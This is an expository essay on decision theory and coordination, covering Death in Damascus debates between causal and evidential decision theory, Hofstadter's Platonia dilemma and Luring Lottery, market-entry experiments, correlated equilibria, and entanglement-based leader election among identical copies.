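William Harper argued in 1986 that a traveller who reasons his way to perfect indecision has already become a chance device, since something other than reasoning must settle where he goes. Lu uses this to defend CDT. If the traveller can randomize in his head or toss his own penny, he has no reason to buy a coin. This is a good reason to refuse the merchant only if Death can't foresee how the indecision ends. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that another defence of CDT based on mixed decisions relies, in many such cases,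 on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility.

Wolfgang Schwarz's reply (2017), also titled *Dicing with death*, distinguishes four cases by what Death can foresee. The table gives the average payoffs that Schwarz first assigns to the two theories.

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − f |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − f |
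| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the top two cases, so Schwarz thinks they count against EDT if they count against either theory. In this comparison, CDT agents have a free chance device and EDT agents don't. An EDT agent who could list "let my indecision settle it" among her options would value it at 5 in those cases and prefer it to the merchant's coin.

Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision in Ahmed's example, which is the third case. If Death foresees how the indecision ends, an undecided traveller is sure to die, so any definite option looks better to him. But CDT has no stable answer, because he can't settle on any of these options. He can't settle on a city, for the usual reason. He can't settle on the coin either, because once he is sure that he will buy it, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city and would rather choose one himself and save the fee.

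Schwarz, who describes himself as a friend of CDT, finds this "a little awkward" but not absurd. Suppose the merchant demands both of the traveller's arms in exchange for the coin. A traveller who is fairly sure he will accept has good reason to think he could ride straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that buying the coin seems obviously right because people assume one of the options must be rational and can see that riding straight to either city isn't. He notes that if CDT needs an extra rule for such cases, buying the coin is best on one natural measure.

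Lu doubts that the story makes sense. If Death predicts by simulating the traveller's reasoning, the simulation also ends in perfect indecision and can't reveal which city he will pick. This is true of a simulation that covers only his reasoning. But unless whatever breaks the tie depends on physical chance, it also happens in his brain, and a more complete simulation would include it.

Lu adds that CDT is right even if Death does have this power, and compares two penalty kicks. In each, the goalkeeper saves 99% of kicks, and you have a gadget that randomizes your aim but leaves a small scar on your hand. If the goalkeeper watches your muscles until you kick, you should use the gadget. If he commits to a guess when you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks you shouldn't, because you can no longer affect his guess. Lu's view is that people favour the merchant's coin because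 they confuse Death with a goalkeeper who is still watching.

The example may not persuade anyone who believes the goalkeeper's record, because players who aim for themselves score 1% of the time against him and would score half the time with the gadget. Lu concedes that CDT agents do badly against a Death who foresees everything but the coin, but blames the bizarre situation rather than the theory. As in Newcomb's problem, the disagreement is over whether the success of people who choose a certain way is evidence that they choose rationally.

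Joyce's defence, as Gallow reports it, is that an undecided agent should "pick" a vial, that is, choose between equally good options without further reasoning. Gallow, who calls himself a lapsed causal decision theorist, wanted to be convinced, but he is troubled by a difference that Joyce himself points out. If you first choose between following the coin and leaving the pick until later, CDT recommends paying for the coin, because leaving the pick until later causes you to have a 60% chance of drinking poison. If the coin and the two vials are all on offer at once, CDT recommends refusing the coin, and you are left with the same unreliable pick. Gallow can't see why this should make a difference, since in both cases the pick comes after the reasoning has ended. In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) responds to a related argument by Jack Spencer by proposing a form of CDT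 that values present and future acts in the same way.

### When Omega punishes randomising

Robert Nozick, who introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969, used a footnote to rule out random choices. The predictor leaves the million dollars out of the second box if it foresees that you will consciously randomize, whether by tossing a coin or by deciding according to whether the next object you see is blue. This rule also specifies what the predictor does when it foresees a coin toss, which the Parabox leaves open.

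Armendt cites a harsher version of Death in Damascus, from a 1985 paper by Paul Weirich. If the man randomizes, Death will know and will abandon his appointments to find him wherever he is. The coin no longer gives the man a chance of survival, so neither EDT nor FDT would pay for it. Both return to their earlier advice, which is to die in the cheaper city.

CDT's verdict depends on what triggers the penalty. Weirich's Death responds to the randomizing itself, so tossing a coin causes the man's death, and CDT rejects it. Suppose instead that Death acts on a forecast, as Nozick's predictor does, and has already arranged to kill the man in both cities if Death foresaw a toss. Refusing to toss cannot change this. Wherever Death is waiting, tossing a free coin has the average value of going to the two cities, so a CDT agent who is indifferent between the cities is also indifferent to tossing.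 An EDT agent avoids tossing because it is evidence that Death is waiting in both cities.

A milder penalty for tossing a coin may not be worth avoiding. If players who toss survive with probability r, tossing is better than being predictable when r is greater than 1 − a. If Omega predicts 90% of predictable players correctly and kills 80% of those who toss, the coin doubles a player's chance of survival, from 10% to 20%.

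One commenter on the Parabox suggested checking the records of earlier prisoners to learn which kind of captor one faces. If half of those who randomized survived and the predictable ones did worse, Omega is simply predicting as well as it can, and the prisoner should toss a coin. If the predictable ones did better, Omega is favouring them instead of trying to match their choices. It is then punishing prisoners for how they decide rather than for choosing what it forecast, and the commenter advises copying whichever predictable prisoners survived most often. Armendt makes the related point that penalties like Weirich's restrict the decision-maker's options from outside.

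Because Nozick wrote "consciously", his condition doesn't cover Harper's traveller, who doesn't decide to randomize. The traveller reasons until he has no preference between the cities, and then something he can't observe determines which one he goes to. If Death can't foresee that process and doesn't count it as randomizing, the traveller has an even chance of survival and pays no fee.

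## Twenty players, of whom exactly one must act

In his June 1983 *Scientific American* column, Hofstadter described a game that twenty players lose if they all do the same thing. You receive a letter from S. N. Platonia, an Oklahoma oil trillionaire who has chosen twenty leading rational thinkers, including you. Each of you may send him a telegram within 48 hours. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars; otherwise, nobody wins anything. You don't know who the other players are, and Platonia will withdraw the offer if anyone tries to find out. The winner must agree in writing never to share the money with another player.

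Hofstadter called this the Platonia dilemma. A superrational player expects all twenty to reach the same strategy, which rules out both pure strategies, because nobody wins if all twenty send a telegram or all twenty refrain. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, this game has no good outcome in which everyone makes the same choice.

Hofstadter's solution is for each player to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. The players still share a strategy, but their dice can land differently, as two copies' private coins could.

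### Why the die has twenty sides

Suppose each of N players sends a telegram with probability p. A given player is the only sender if she sends one and the other N − 1 don't, which has probability p(1 − p)^(N−1). Any of the N players could be the one, so

Chance of exactly one telegram = Np(1 − p)^(N−1)

The slope of this formula is N(1 − p)^(N−2) × (1 − Np). It is positive when p is below 1/N and negative when p is above it, so the chance of success is highest at p = 1/N, where the players send one telegram on average. That chance is (1 − 1/N)^(N−1).

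If each of N players sends a telegram with probability 1/N, two players each toss a fair coin and win half the time, as in the original game. With twenty players, the chance of winning is 0.95^19, or about 0.377. No telegram arrives about 36% of the time, and more than one arrives about 26% of the time. As N grows, the chance of winning falls towards 1/e, about 0.368, so a million players would do almost as well as twenty.

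The die must suit the number of players. If all twenty tossed fair coins instead, they would succeed about once in 52,000 attempts. Smaller mismatches do less harm. A ten-sided die gives them a 27% chance of success, and a forty-sided die gives them a 31% chance.

### Obeying a bad roll

With the right die, each player has a chance of just under 2% of winning the billion, worth about $19 million on average. Hofstadter reports that many people object that if your die comes up wrong, you are certain to get nothing by holding back, so you might as well send the telegram anyway. He answers that anyone who would do this never decided to abide by the die. For players who doubt their willpower, he imagines a button that rolls the die and immediately sends the telegram or doesn't, with no chance to interfere.

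His answer explains what it means to commit to the die, but not why a player should keep the commitment. That depends on who the other players are. If they are her exact copies and a bad roll leads her to send a telegram anyway, every other copy with a bad roll does the same. Those with good rolls send theirs as planned, so Platonia gets twenty telegrams and she gains nothing by disobeying. If she cares only about her own winnings, she gains nothing by obeying either, since any prize will go to another copy. She is therefore indifferent if she starts reasoning only after the roll. Her reason to hold back comes from the plan as a whole, which a UDT1.1 agent would choose before rolling.

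Now suppose the others are strangers who will follow their dice rolls. The chance that none of them sends a telegram is 0.95^19, again about 37.7%. A player who sends hers whatever she rolls is therefore twenty times as likely to win as one who follows her roll. If a second player reasons the same way, nobody can win.

Platonia's ban on sharing creates this temptation. If the winner had to divide the billion equally among all twenty, every player would want exactly one telegram to arrive, whoever sent it. After a bad roll, sending a telegram would work if none of the other nineteen sent one, and not sending would work if exactly one of them did. Both have probability 0.95^19, so the player would have no reason to disobey the roll. This fits the theorem that when all players receive the same payoff, the best strategy for them all to use is an equilibrium. Under Platonia's actual rules, sending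 is never worse for the sender than not sending, and it is better if there is any chance that nobody else sends. The only equilibrium in which all twenty use the same strategy is therefore for all of them to send telegrams and get nothing.

### When every player needs a different option

In the Platonia dilemma, nineteen of the twenty players can do the same thing. A stricter game is like that of the forgetful person with n buttons, but with n players instead of n awakenings. They win only if no two of them pick the same option. If each player picks at random, with equal probabilities, there are nⁿ equally likely combinations of picks. In n! of them (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), all the picks are different. The players therefore win with probability

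n!/nⁿ

Equal probabilities are best, as they were for the buttons. If all n players use the same probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, they win with probability n! × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, which is highest when p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are equal.

The table compares the best results that players who share a strategy can achieve in the two games.

| Players | Exactly one must act | All must pick different options |
|---|---|---|
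| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.00036 |
| 20 | 0.377 | 0.00000002 |

With two players the games are the same, but the odds soon diverge. Going from n players to n + 1 multiplies the chance of winning the stricter game by (n/(n + 1))ⁿ, which also approaches 1/e as n grows. In a large group, each additional player therefore cuts the chance by almost two thirds. Twenty players would win about once in 43 million attempts.

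Both games become trivial if the players are numbered 1 to n. In the Platonia dilemma, the policy "send a telegram if your number is 1" always succeeds. In the stricter game, the policy "take the option with your number" always succeeds too. Other policies would work equally well, since any number could be the one that sends, and the twenty options can be assigned to the twenty numbers in more than two quintillion ways. Copies can break this tie between policies the same way the two numbered copies did.

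The Platonia dilemma can be solved by marking one player instead of numbering all twenty. If one invitation is on blue paper and the rest are on white, and everyone knows this, the player with the blue one can send the telegram. In the stricter game, each copy needs a different mark.

### The Luring Lottery

At the end of the June column, Hofstadter announced a real game, the Luring Lottery, open to anyone. The prize was $1,000,000/N, where N was the number of entries. People could enter as many times as they liked by writing a positive integer on a postcard. Someone who wrote "100" would have a hundred times the chance of someone who wrote "1", but would add a hundred entries to N and so shrink the prize.

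A second entry in this game halves the prize instead of destroying it, as it would in the Platonia dilemma, so the ideal die has somewhat fewer sides than there are players. In his September column, Hofstadter estimated that 10,000 people had read the puzzle carefully and thought seriously about it, out of a circulation of about a million. He calculated that each should have rolled a 6,667-sided die and submitted a single entry if one particular face came up. That would produce one and a half entries on average, with a 22% chance of none, and an expected pot of nearly $520,000. The expected pot would fall to about $485,000 with a 10,000-sided die, because the lottery would more often have no entries, and to about $380,000 with a 3,000-sided die, because of extra entries.

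Instead, Hofstadter received more than 2,000 postcards and letters. The most common number was 1, entered by 1,133 people. Another 61 wrote 100, 33 wrote a million, and 14 wrote a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol zeros (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Some filled their cards with nines, or with exclamation marks to denote repeated factorials. A few used mathematical logic to define numbers so large that he doubted anyone could tell which was the largest. The 33 entries of a million alone would have cut the prize to about three cents. He never worked out who had won because the prize was practically zero.

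Many of those who wrote "1" congratulated themselves on cooperating. Hofstadter replied "Hogwash!", because real cooperators would have rolled a die and almost certainly stayed out. Even if nobody else had entered, the 1,133 single entries would have left a prize of only $883.

A few readers did write to say that they had rolled dice and stayed out because of the result. Finney (2006), in *Superrationality*, a message to an internet mailing list, recalled doing the same with a book of random numbers. He guessed that there were about 100,000 participants, made up a five-digit number, and put his finger on a page with his eyes closed. The numbers didn't match, so he didn't enter. His estimate was ten times Hofstadter's. If Hofstadter's 10,000 readers had all used Finney's odds, there would have been a 90% chance of no entries. Exact copies would make the same estimate, but strangers who want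 to follow a superrational strategy may make different estimates and so enter with different probabilities.

Selfish readers had good reason to write large numbers. Suppose a reader expects everyone else to submit K entries in total. If she submits k, she wins with probability k/(k + K), and the prize is $1,000,000/(k + K), so she can expect

$1,000,000 × k/(k + K)²

This is highest when k equals K, so she should match everyone else's entries combined. If she expects 1,132 others to enter once each, a single entry is worth about 78 cents to her, while 1,132 entries are worth about $221. But at most two people can each match the combined total of everyone else, so with three or more selfish players, someone always wants to write a larger number.

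This explains some of the escalation, but hardly the googolplexes. A reader who is the only one to enter a googolplex will almost certainly win, but the prize will be worth almost nothing. Hofstadter suspected that nearly everyone who entered a number above a million expected to be the only one. If he was right, they cared more about winning than about the money.

The lottery shows that strangers can't be relied on to act like copies, even when they have read the same argument for doing so. It is weaker evidence about how the typical reader thought, because one enormous number was enough to destroy the prize. Nobody knows how many of the readers who didn't write in had rolled a die and how many had ignored the lottery. Hofstadter had expected a result like this, which was one reason he was sure the lottery posed no risk to the magazine.

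### Crowding into a market

Strangers do better when the penalty for a mistake is smaller. In a market-entry game, each player either enters a market or stays out for a fixed payment. Entering pays more than staying out if few others enter, and less if many do. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran an early version in the 1980s. *Coordination and Miss-Coordination in Market Entry Games* (Bejarano and Shortle, 2011) quotes his recollection that within a few trials the number of entrants came within one or two of the equilibrium number. This struck him as "magical", because the players weren't following any strategy he could make sense of.

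Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, observed the same thing in groups of twenty. The number of entrants quickly came to fit the Nash equilibrium, although the players differed considerably in how they decided. These differences did not diminish with practice in a later experiment, reported in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*. People who play differently can therefore produce roughly the right number of entrants together, but winning Platonia's billion requires exactly one sender on the only attempt.

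Some groups learn to have exactly the right number of players enter. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, had 54 students play in groups of six for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8. If m players entered, each of them got $8 + $2 × (2.1 − m), which is $8.20 for two entrants and $6.20 for three. In a pure equilibrium, two players enter and four stay out. In another equilibrium, each player enters with probability 0.22, but then exactly two enter only about 27% of the time.

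In some groups, players saw only their own payoffs, and in others they also learned how many players had entered. In both conditions, the players moved only slowly towards fixed roles. In a third condition, players could also see what each of the others, identified by number, had done. One of the three groups in this condition settled into a pure equilibrium at round 54, and the same two players entered every round until the end. Another settled into one at round 85. The third stayed in one for only seven rounds.

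The two theories of learning that Duffy and Hopkins tested predicted that players would eventually settle into fixed roles, but neither predicted that seeing individual choices would make a difference. A likely explanation is that a player who knows the same two people keep entering can safely stay out, whereas a player who knows only that two people entered last time can't tell whether they will enter again. The players began with the same instructions and incentives, but the record of their past choices let them tell one another apart.

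People coordinate less well when the market has a fixed number of places, as in Platonia's game, which has one. In *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity*, Zwick and Rapoport (2002) studied groups of six who had to pay a fee to enter, and found that not even the total number of entrants converged to equilibrium. Some players always made the same choice. Others seemed to choose at random, with either the equilibrium probabilities or their own. The largest share of players adjusted their choices from round to round in a way that no random strategy would produce. In a working paper on the same experiment, Zwick and Rapoport attributed the failure to features of the payoffs that made players compete strongly for the places.

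The way a market divides its rewards matters too. Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni (2022), in *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets*, had 154 students play in groups of fourteen, for 20 rounds under each of two rules. Under one rule, the entrants shared the market's total payoff equally, and under the other, a random draw gave it all to one entrant. For a given number of entrants, the average payoff was the same under both rules. Players who stayed out earned 45 points. Three entrants would earn an average of 51.7 points, but a fourth would lower the average to 43.8, so players who cared only about their average payoff would produce between 3 and 3.8 entrants at equilibrium.

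On average, 4.39 players entered when they shared the payoff, and 6.08 when one of them took it all. With six entrants, each could expect only about 33 points, well below the 45 for staying out. Players who disliked risk should have entered less often under the winner-take-all rule. Laferrière and colleagues found no evidence that players misjudged how many others would enter, believed they could influence the draw, or enjoyed beating other people. Their results pointed instead to a well-known tendency to give small probabilities too much weight, which makes a slight chance of a large prize look better than it is.

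## Copies that compete for the better role

Suppose the prizes are unequal. If the copies choose differently, whoever picked A gets 2 and whoever picked B gets 1. If they match, both get 0. Each copy cares only about its own prize. The copies aren't numbered, but each has a private coin that it can bias as it likes.

| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks A** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
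| **Player 1 picks B** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Both copies still prefer differing to matching, but each would like to be the one who picks A.

### Two thirds or one half

A game theorist would look for a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. If the other player picks A with probability p, the two options are worth

Pick A: 2(1 − p)

Pick B: p

If one option had a higher expected payoff, both players would choose it every time and get nothing. The expected payoffs must therefore be equal, which happens when each player picks A with probability p = 2/3. A player who picks A then wins 2 one time in three, and a player who picks B wins 1 two times in three, so the expected payoff is 2/3 either way.

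Copies who choose one strategy for both of them reach a different answer. A given copy picks A while the other picks B with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely. The copy therefore expects

2p(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 3p(1 − p)

This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 3/4.

The two methods disagree about whether the other copy's probability stays fixed when an agent changes its own. Against a player who tosses a fair coin, always picking A is worth 1, which is more than the 3/4 from tossing a coin too, so a player who could change strategy alone would switch to A. A copy can't, because the other copy would also switch and both would get nothing. A CDT agent treats the other copy's probability as fixed, so its expectations are stable only when the probability of picking A is 2/3. EDT, UDT and superrational agents toss a fair coin out of self-interest, because a shared probability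 of one half gives each of them the largest expected prize.

When the prizes were equal, both methods gave a probability of one half. In general, if A is worth a and B is worth b, the equilibrium probability of picking A is a/(a + b), and each player expects ab/(a + b). The best shared probability is always one half, which gives each player an expected (a + b)/4.

| Prize for A | Prize for B | Probability of A at equilibrium | Expected prize at equilibrium | Expected prize with a fair coin |
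|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.91 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 100/101 | 0.99 | 25.25 |

Raising the prize for A hardly helps players at the equilibrium, because they must be indifferent between A and B, and B never gives them more than 1. In the last row, they both pick A about 98% of the time.

As in the Platonia dilemma, the best shared strategy is not an equilibrium, because the players don't all receive the same payoff. Suppose a copy's coin comes up B. Its expected payoff from following the coin is 1/2, because the other copy picks A half the time. Switching to A would raise its expected payoff to 1 if the other copy still followed its own coin. But if both copies switch whenever their coins come up B, both always pick A and get nothing.

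### A device that assigns the roles

Omega can raise the copies' average prize by dealing each of them a card. One card is marked "A" and the other "B", and a fair coin toss decides who gets which. Each copy sees only its own card. If both follow their cards, they always choose differently, and each is equally likely to get 2 or 1. The average is 1.5, twice the most they can average with private coins. No plan could give both copies a higher average, because their prizes never add up to more than 3.

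Even a selfish copy does best by following her card if the other copy follows hers. A copy with the A card knows that the other has the B card, so she gets 2 by picking A and nothing by picking B. A copy with the B card gets 1 by picking B. She would rather have had the A card, but if she picks A, both copies pick A and she gets nothing.

Robert Aumann introduced this kind of solution, called a correlated equilibrium, in 1974. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) defines it as an arrangement in which chance selects a combination of actions, each player learns the action suggested to them, and no player can gain by departing from the suggestions while the others follow them. One of his examples is the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. It has the same prizes of 2 and 1, and renaming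 one player's options turns it into the present game.

A traffic light works the same way. *Correlated Equilibrium*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes it as a fair randomizing device that sends one driver ahead while the other waits. A driver who sees red would rather have seen green, but she stops because the other driver has a green light and is about to cross.

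The definition of correlated equilibrium doesn't require the device to be fair. If Player 1 gets the A card with probability w, Player 1 averages 1 + w and Player 2 averages 2 − w. Obeying the device is stable for every w, even if the same player always gets the A card.

Aumann proved that players always produce a correlated equilibrium if they start from the same probabilities and it is common knowledge that each maximizes expected payoff given their information. Copies who toss fair private coins don't produce one, since a copy whose coin lands on B would gain by switching alone. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the copies aren't rational in Aumann's sense. His test of rationality holds the other player's action fixed while a player considers switching, as CDT does.

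The cards raise a new difficulty for agents who take logical correlation into account. "A" and "B" are different inputs, like the numbers 1 and 2, so a copy needs a policy for responding to them. The copies always win if both do what their cards say, or if both do the opposite. Before the deal, each of these policies is worth 1.5 to each copy, and they only need to choose the same one. Once they have looked at their cards, they have opposite interests. The copy with the A card prefers that both obey, since she then gets 2 instead of 1. The copy with the B card prefers that both do the opposite, for the same reason. If each adopts the policy she now prefers, both pick A.

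When the prizes were equal, any shared tie-breaking rule was good enough. Here the copies' cards give them reasons to break the tie differently. A UDT1.1 agent avoids this problem by choosing a policy before it considers its card. An agent that has already looked at its card can still reach the right answer by reasoning about the other copy's position. A copy with the A card has no reason to disobey it, so a copy with the B card should expect the other to pick A, and should pick B itself.

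People follow such devices fairly often, though not always. Forges and Ray review the experiments in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (2024). In one, Duffy and Feltovich found that players followed about 75% of recommendations when obeying was an equilibrium, and 53% when it wasn't. Anbarci, Feltovich and Gurdal found that players obeyed less as the prizes became more unequal.

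Duffy, Lai and Lim found that more players coordinated when the device named an action than when it displayed a code. In theory, a code should work just as well, since any two different signals can separate the players. But players who see a code must also settle what each signal means, whereas for players who see the word "A", the obvious policy is to play A. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* raises this suspicion about correlated equilibrium, remarking that the signals are "already semantic".

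### A coin that both copies can see

Omega might instead toss one coin and show both copies the result, but this helps no more than shared random numbers did. Under the policy "A on heads, B on tails", both copies see the same result and pick the same option. They can still toss private coins afterwards, but their expected prize is 3p(1 − p) whatever the public coin showed, so it can't exceed 3/4.

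The public coin becomes useful if the copies also have numbers. They can then adopt the policy "number 1 takes A on heads, and number 2 takes A on tails", with the other copy taking B. The table shows the most each combination can give them, assuming they also have private coins and that numbered copies without a public coin use a fixed policy.

| | No numbers | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **No public coin** | 3/4 each | 2 for one copy, 1 for the other |
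| **Public coin** | 3/4 each | 1.5 each on average |

The numbers make the copies choose differently, and the coin gives them equal chances of the better role. If Omega had handed out the numbers at random, each copy would already have had an equal chance before learning its number, so the coin would not change that chance.

Any difference between the players can take the place of numbers. In the battle of the sexes, one person prefers boxing and the other prefers ballet. If they agree to go to boxing on heads and ballet on tails, each toss gives one of them their preferred event. This works because they have different tastes. Two copies who know their options only as "my favourite" and "the other's favourite" can't use the coin this way.

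A commenter on *Identifiability Problem* suggested that players without traffic lights might use other signals from their surroundings, which could explain practices such as reading entrails. This could work for two villages that inspect the same sheep, since they can read the omen as favouring one village by name. But two copies with no names would either both read the omen as favouring themselves or both read it as favouring the other.

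The copies' signals must differ but need not be secret. Each copy can work out the other's card from her own, so Omega could lay both cards face up, provided each copy knew which was hers. Secrecy does matter in some related games, such as the version of chicken in *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell* (Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev, 2017). In that game, two players each dare or back down. They get nothing if both dare, and 6 each if both back down. If only one dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2.

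In the symmetric Nash equilibrium of this game, each player dares with probability 1/3 and expects about 4.67. A traffic light that signals one player to dare and the other to back down gives them only 4.5 on average. They can average 5.25 with a mediator who tells both to back down half the time, and otherwise tells one of them, chosen at random, to dare and the other to back down. A player told to back down estimates a 1/3 chance that the other will dare. Both options are then worth about 4.67 to her, so she has no reason to disobey. If she could see that the other player had also been told to back down, she would dare and get 7.

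### Entangled particles

The copies can also use quantum entanglement, instead of different cards, to choose differently. Each copy gets one of two particles in an entangled state called a singlet. If the copies measure their particles in the same way, each gets 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two results are always opposite. If each copy picks A when she gets 1 and B when she gets 0, they win every time and average 1.5 each. They have the same reason to follow this rule as they had to follow the cards.

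The copies can't use their particles to send each other messages, because neither can choose which result she gets. Unlike private coin flips, though, the results are not independent, and the copies need them to be opposite.

D'Hondt and Panangaden, in *The Computational Power of the W and GHZ states*, apply this to leader election, the problem of getting exactly one processor in a network to act as leader. Their processors are anonymous, meaning they run the same program, start with the same ordinary data, and share a quantum state that stays the same if any two of them trade places. Like copies without numbers, they can't elect a leader by deterministic classical means. Private coin flips can produce a leader but can't guarantee one within any fixed time. Two processors that share a singlet can elect a leader in a single step.

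For larger groups, D'Hondt and Panangaden use the W state. With three particles, it is an equal combination of three possibilities

100, 010, 001

where each digit is the result for one particle. When all three are measured, exactly one gives 1, and each is equally likely to be that one. The W state of N particles works the same way, so it solves any game in which exactly one of N players must act. D'Hondt and Panangaden also prove that, in their model, every protocol guaranteed to elect a leader gives all the processors the same chance.

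If Platonia's twenty players shared a W state, the one who measured 1 could send the telegram. They would succeed every time instead of about 38% of the time, and each would expect to win $50 million instead of about $19 million. A player who measured 0 would also no longer be tempted to disobey, because she would know that someone else had measured 1 and that her own telegram would only spoil that player's win. A selfish player would be indifferent, since she gets nothing either way.

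D'Hondt and Panangaden claimed that W states and their close relatives are the only pure states that guarantee a leader. A pure state is, roughly, one that involves no ordinary uncertainty about which state the system is in. Norton (2014), in *W-like states are not Necessary for Totally Correct Quantum Anonymous Leader Election*, found a counterexample. His state requires at least three processors. Either one measures 1 and the rest measure 0, or one measures 0 and the rest measure 1. The processor whose result differs from the others becomes the leader. But the processors must broadcast their results to learn which one that is, so Norton's state doesn't help players who can't communicate.

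D'Hondt and Panangaden point out that handing out sealed envelopes, exactly one of which names its holder as leader, would give the same odds without quantum mechanics. But the envelopes differ before anyone opens them, so whoever prepared them has already broken the symmetry. On the standard account of quantum mechanics, the particles have no such hidden labels and differ only once they are measured.

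*Quantum Solution of Coordination Problems* proposes using pairs of entangled photons, which existing equipment can produce, to coordinate without communication, trusted third parties or prearranged strategies. The claim that players need no prearranged strategy seems too strong, because they must measure their photons in the same way and know what to do with each result. Copies satisfy this condition because they run the same procedure, but strangers would have to agree on a rule beforehand.

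### One program for both players

The economist John Roemer proposed that people sometimes follow Kant's moral law by choosing the action that would be best if everyone took it. Istrate (2021), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)*, notes that superrationality leads to the same definition in simple symmetric games. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that such reasoning resembles magical thinking because it treats other people's choices as though one could influence them. The objection is weaker for exact copies, which use the same strategy even though neither influences the other.

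A rule that everyone should take the same action gives poor results when the best outcomes require different actions. Istrate describes a game where one player gets 100 and the other 200 if they choose differently, but each gets only 10 or 6 if they choose the same action. If both players randomize independently, using the same probabilities, each can expect at most about 79. Istrate thought it plausible that the players would instead agree to give each of the two differing outcomes a 50% chance, which gives each player 150 on average.

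Both players can produce this mixture by running one program. Each has an ID, 1 or 2, and generates a random bit, and both learn both bits. In the terms of the present game, the program could be:

1. If the two bits differ, player 1 picks A and player 2 picks B.
2. If the two bits are the same, player 1 picks B and player 2 picks A.

The players always choose differently, and each has an even chance of the better role. Using two bits also protects against cheating, because as long as one player's bit is fair, the other can't change the odds without seeing that bit first.

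Istrate calls the result a Kantian program equilibrium. All players run the same program, and it leads only to outcomes that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. No other program that meets these two conditions gives every player at least as high an expected payoff and some player a higher one.

These conditions would be too permissive if programs could use IDs freely. Both players could then run a program that always assigns A to player 1. In a prisoner's dilemma, a program could have one player cooperate while the other defects. Istrate doubted that one player's sacrifice should count as Kantian behaviour, and so required programs to treat the players symmetrically. In this game, a program that always gives player 1 the better role fails that test, while the even mixture passes.

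The same idea would improve the odds in the Platonia dilemma if its rules gave the players IDs and let them contact each other. Each of N players would pick a random number from 0 to N − 1, and everyone would learn all the numbers. They would add the numbers and divide by N, and the player whose ID matched the remainder would send the telegram. Each player would win with probability 1/N, as with the W state.

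Istrate concedes that the definition has several weaknesses. It isn't clear whether two programs must be written identically or only behave alike. The definition covers only some games in which all players have the same options, and a game may have infinitely many such equilibria. Istrate suspects that no general and practical definition exists.

### Does logical correlation make the outcome fair?

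The fairness of Istrate's solution comes from the symmetry requirement and the shared random bits. When he described the fault in UDT1, Dai had already written that it might be impossible in general to get a "good and fair" outcome from agents who pursue their own preferences while taking logical correlations into account. If such reasoning could fail even when the agents were copies with the same goal, he saw little reason to trust it when their goals differed. He suggested instead specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and, at the same time, working out how to get them to join.

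One reader replied that another agent's preferences are just information about what it will do. If you know the other agent only wants to pick A, you should pick B. In this game, picking B avoids a match and gets you a prize of 1. But it also leaves the better role to whoever is known to insist on it, so the reply doesn't explain how the agents can coordinate fairly.

Another participant thought the problem was easy if the agents could transfer their winnings. The copy who gets 2 could give half a unit to the other, leaving each with 1.5. He acknowledged that this solution didn't come from logical correlation alone. He had given up on the case where winnings couldn't be transferred, because the literature offered many solutions and none was clearly best. A third participant objected to calling any of this fairness, since the aim was to get the best available deal, not an equal share for everyone.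 The second agreed, and said he meant fairness according to bargaining power.

Istrate's paper shows that the best way to assign the better role depends on the standard used. Suppose Player 1 gets that role with probability w, so that Player 1 averages 1 + w and Player 2 averages 2 − w. Maximizing the players' total doesn't favor any value of w, because the total is always 3. Maximizing the expected prize of the worse-off player gives w = 1/2, while maximizing that of the better-off player means always giving the better role to the same person.

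Copies can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing a policy before they learn their roles. If each is equally likely to end up in either role, each wants the policy with the highest average payoff, so they have no conflict. Choosing early doesn't remove the conflict between agents whose preferences differed from the start, because they would want different things even without knowing their roles.

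## Players who reason alike but are not copies

Copies share habits as well as reasoning, so when two policies are equally good, they can count on choosing the same one. In the comments on Wei Dai's post about the numbered copies, a reader asked what would happen if the players ran different programs and Omega called them ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. Both players still want the same $10 prize, and each knows its own suit. They could win with the policy "the player with the first suit takes A, and the other takes B" if they agreed on which suit comes first, but neither player knows how the other's program stores or sorts the symbols.

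### Suits in no agreed order

Suppose each player takes A if it puts its own suit first, and B otherwise. If both put spades first, ♠ takes A, ♣ takes B, and they win. They also win if both put clubs first. If their orderings differ, they make the same choice and lose. So if they share an ordering with probability q, they win with probability q. If each flips a private coin instead, they win half the time, so using the suits does better than flipping coins only if q is above one half.

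Readers of Dai's post disagreed about whether spades or clubs come first. One said that spades conventionally do, as in the ranking of suits in bridge. Another expected clubs first, because bidding in bridge climbs from the lowest suit to the highest. A third would have sorted the names alphabetically, which also puts clubs first.

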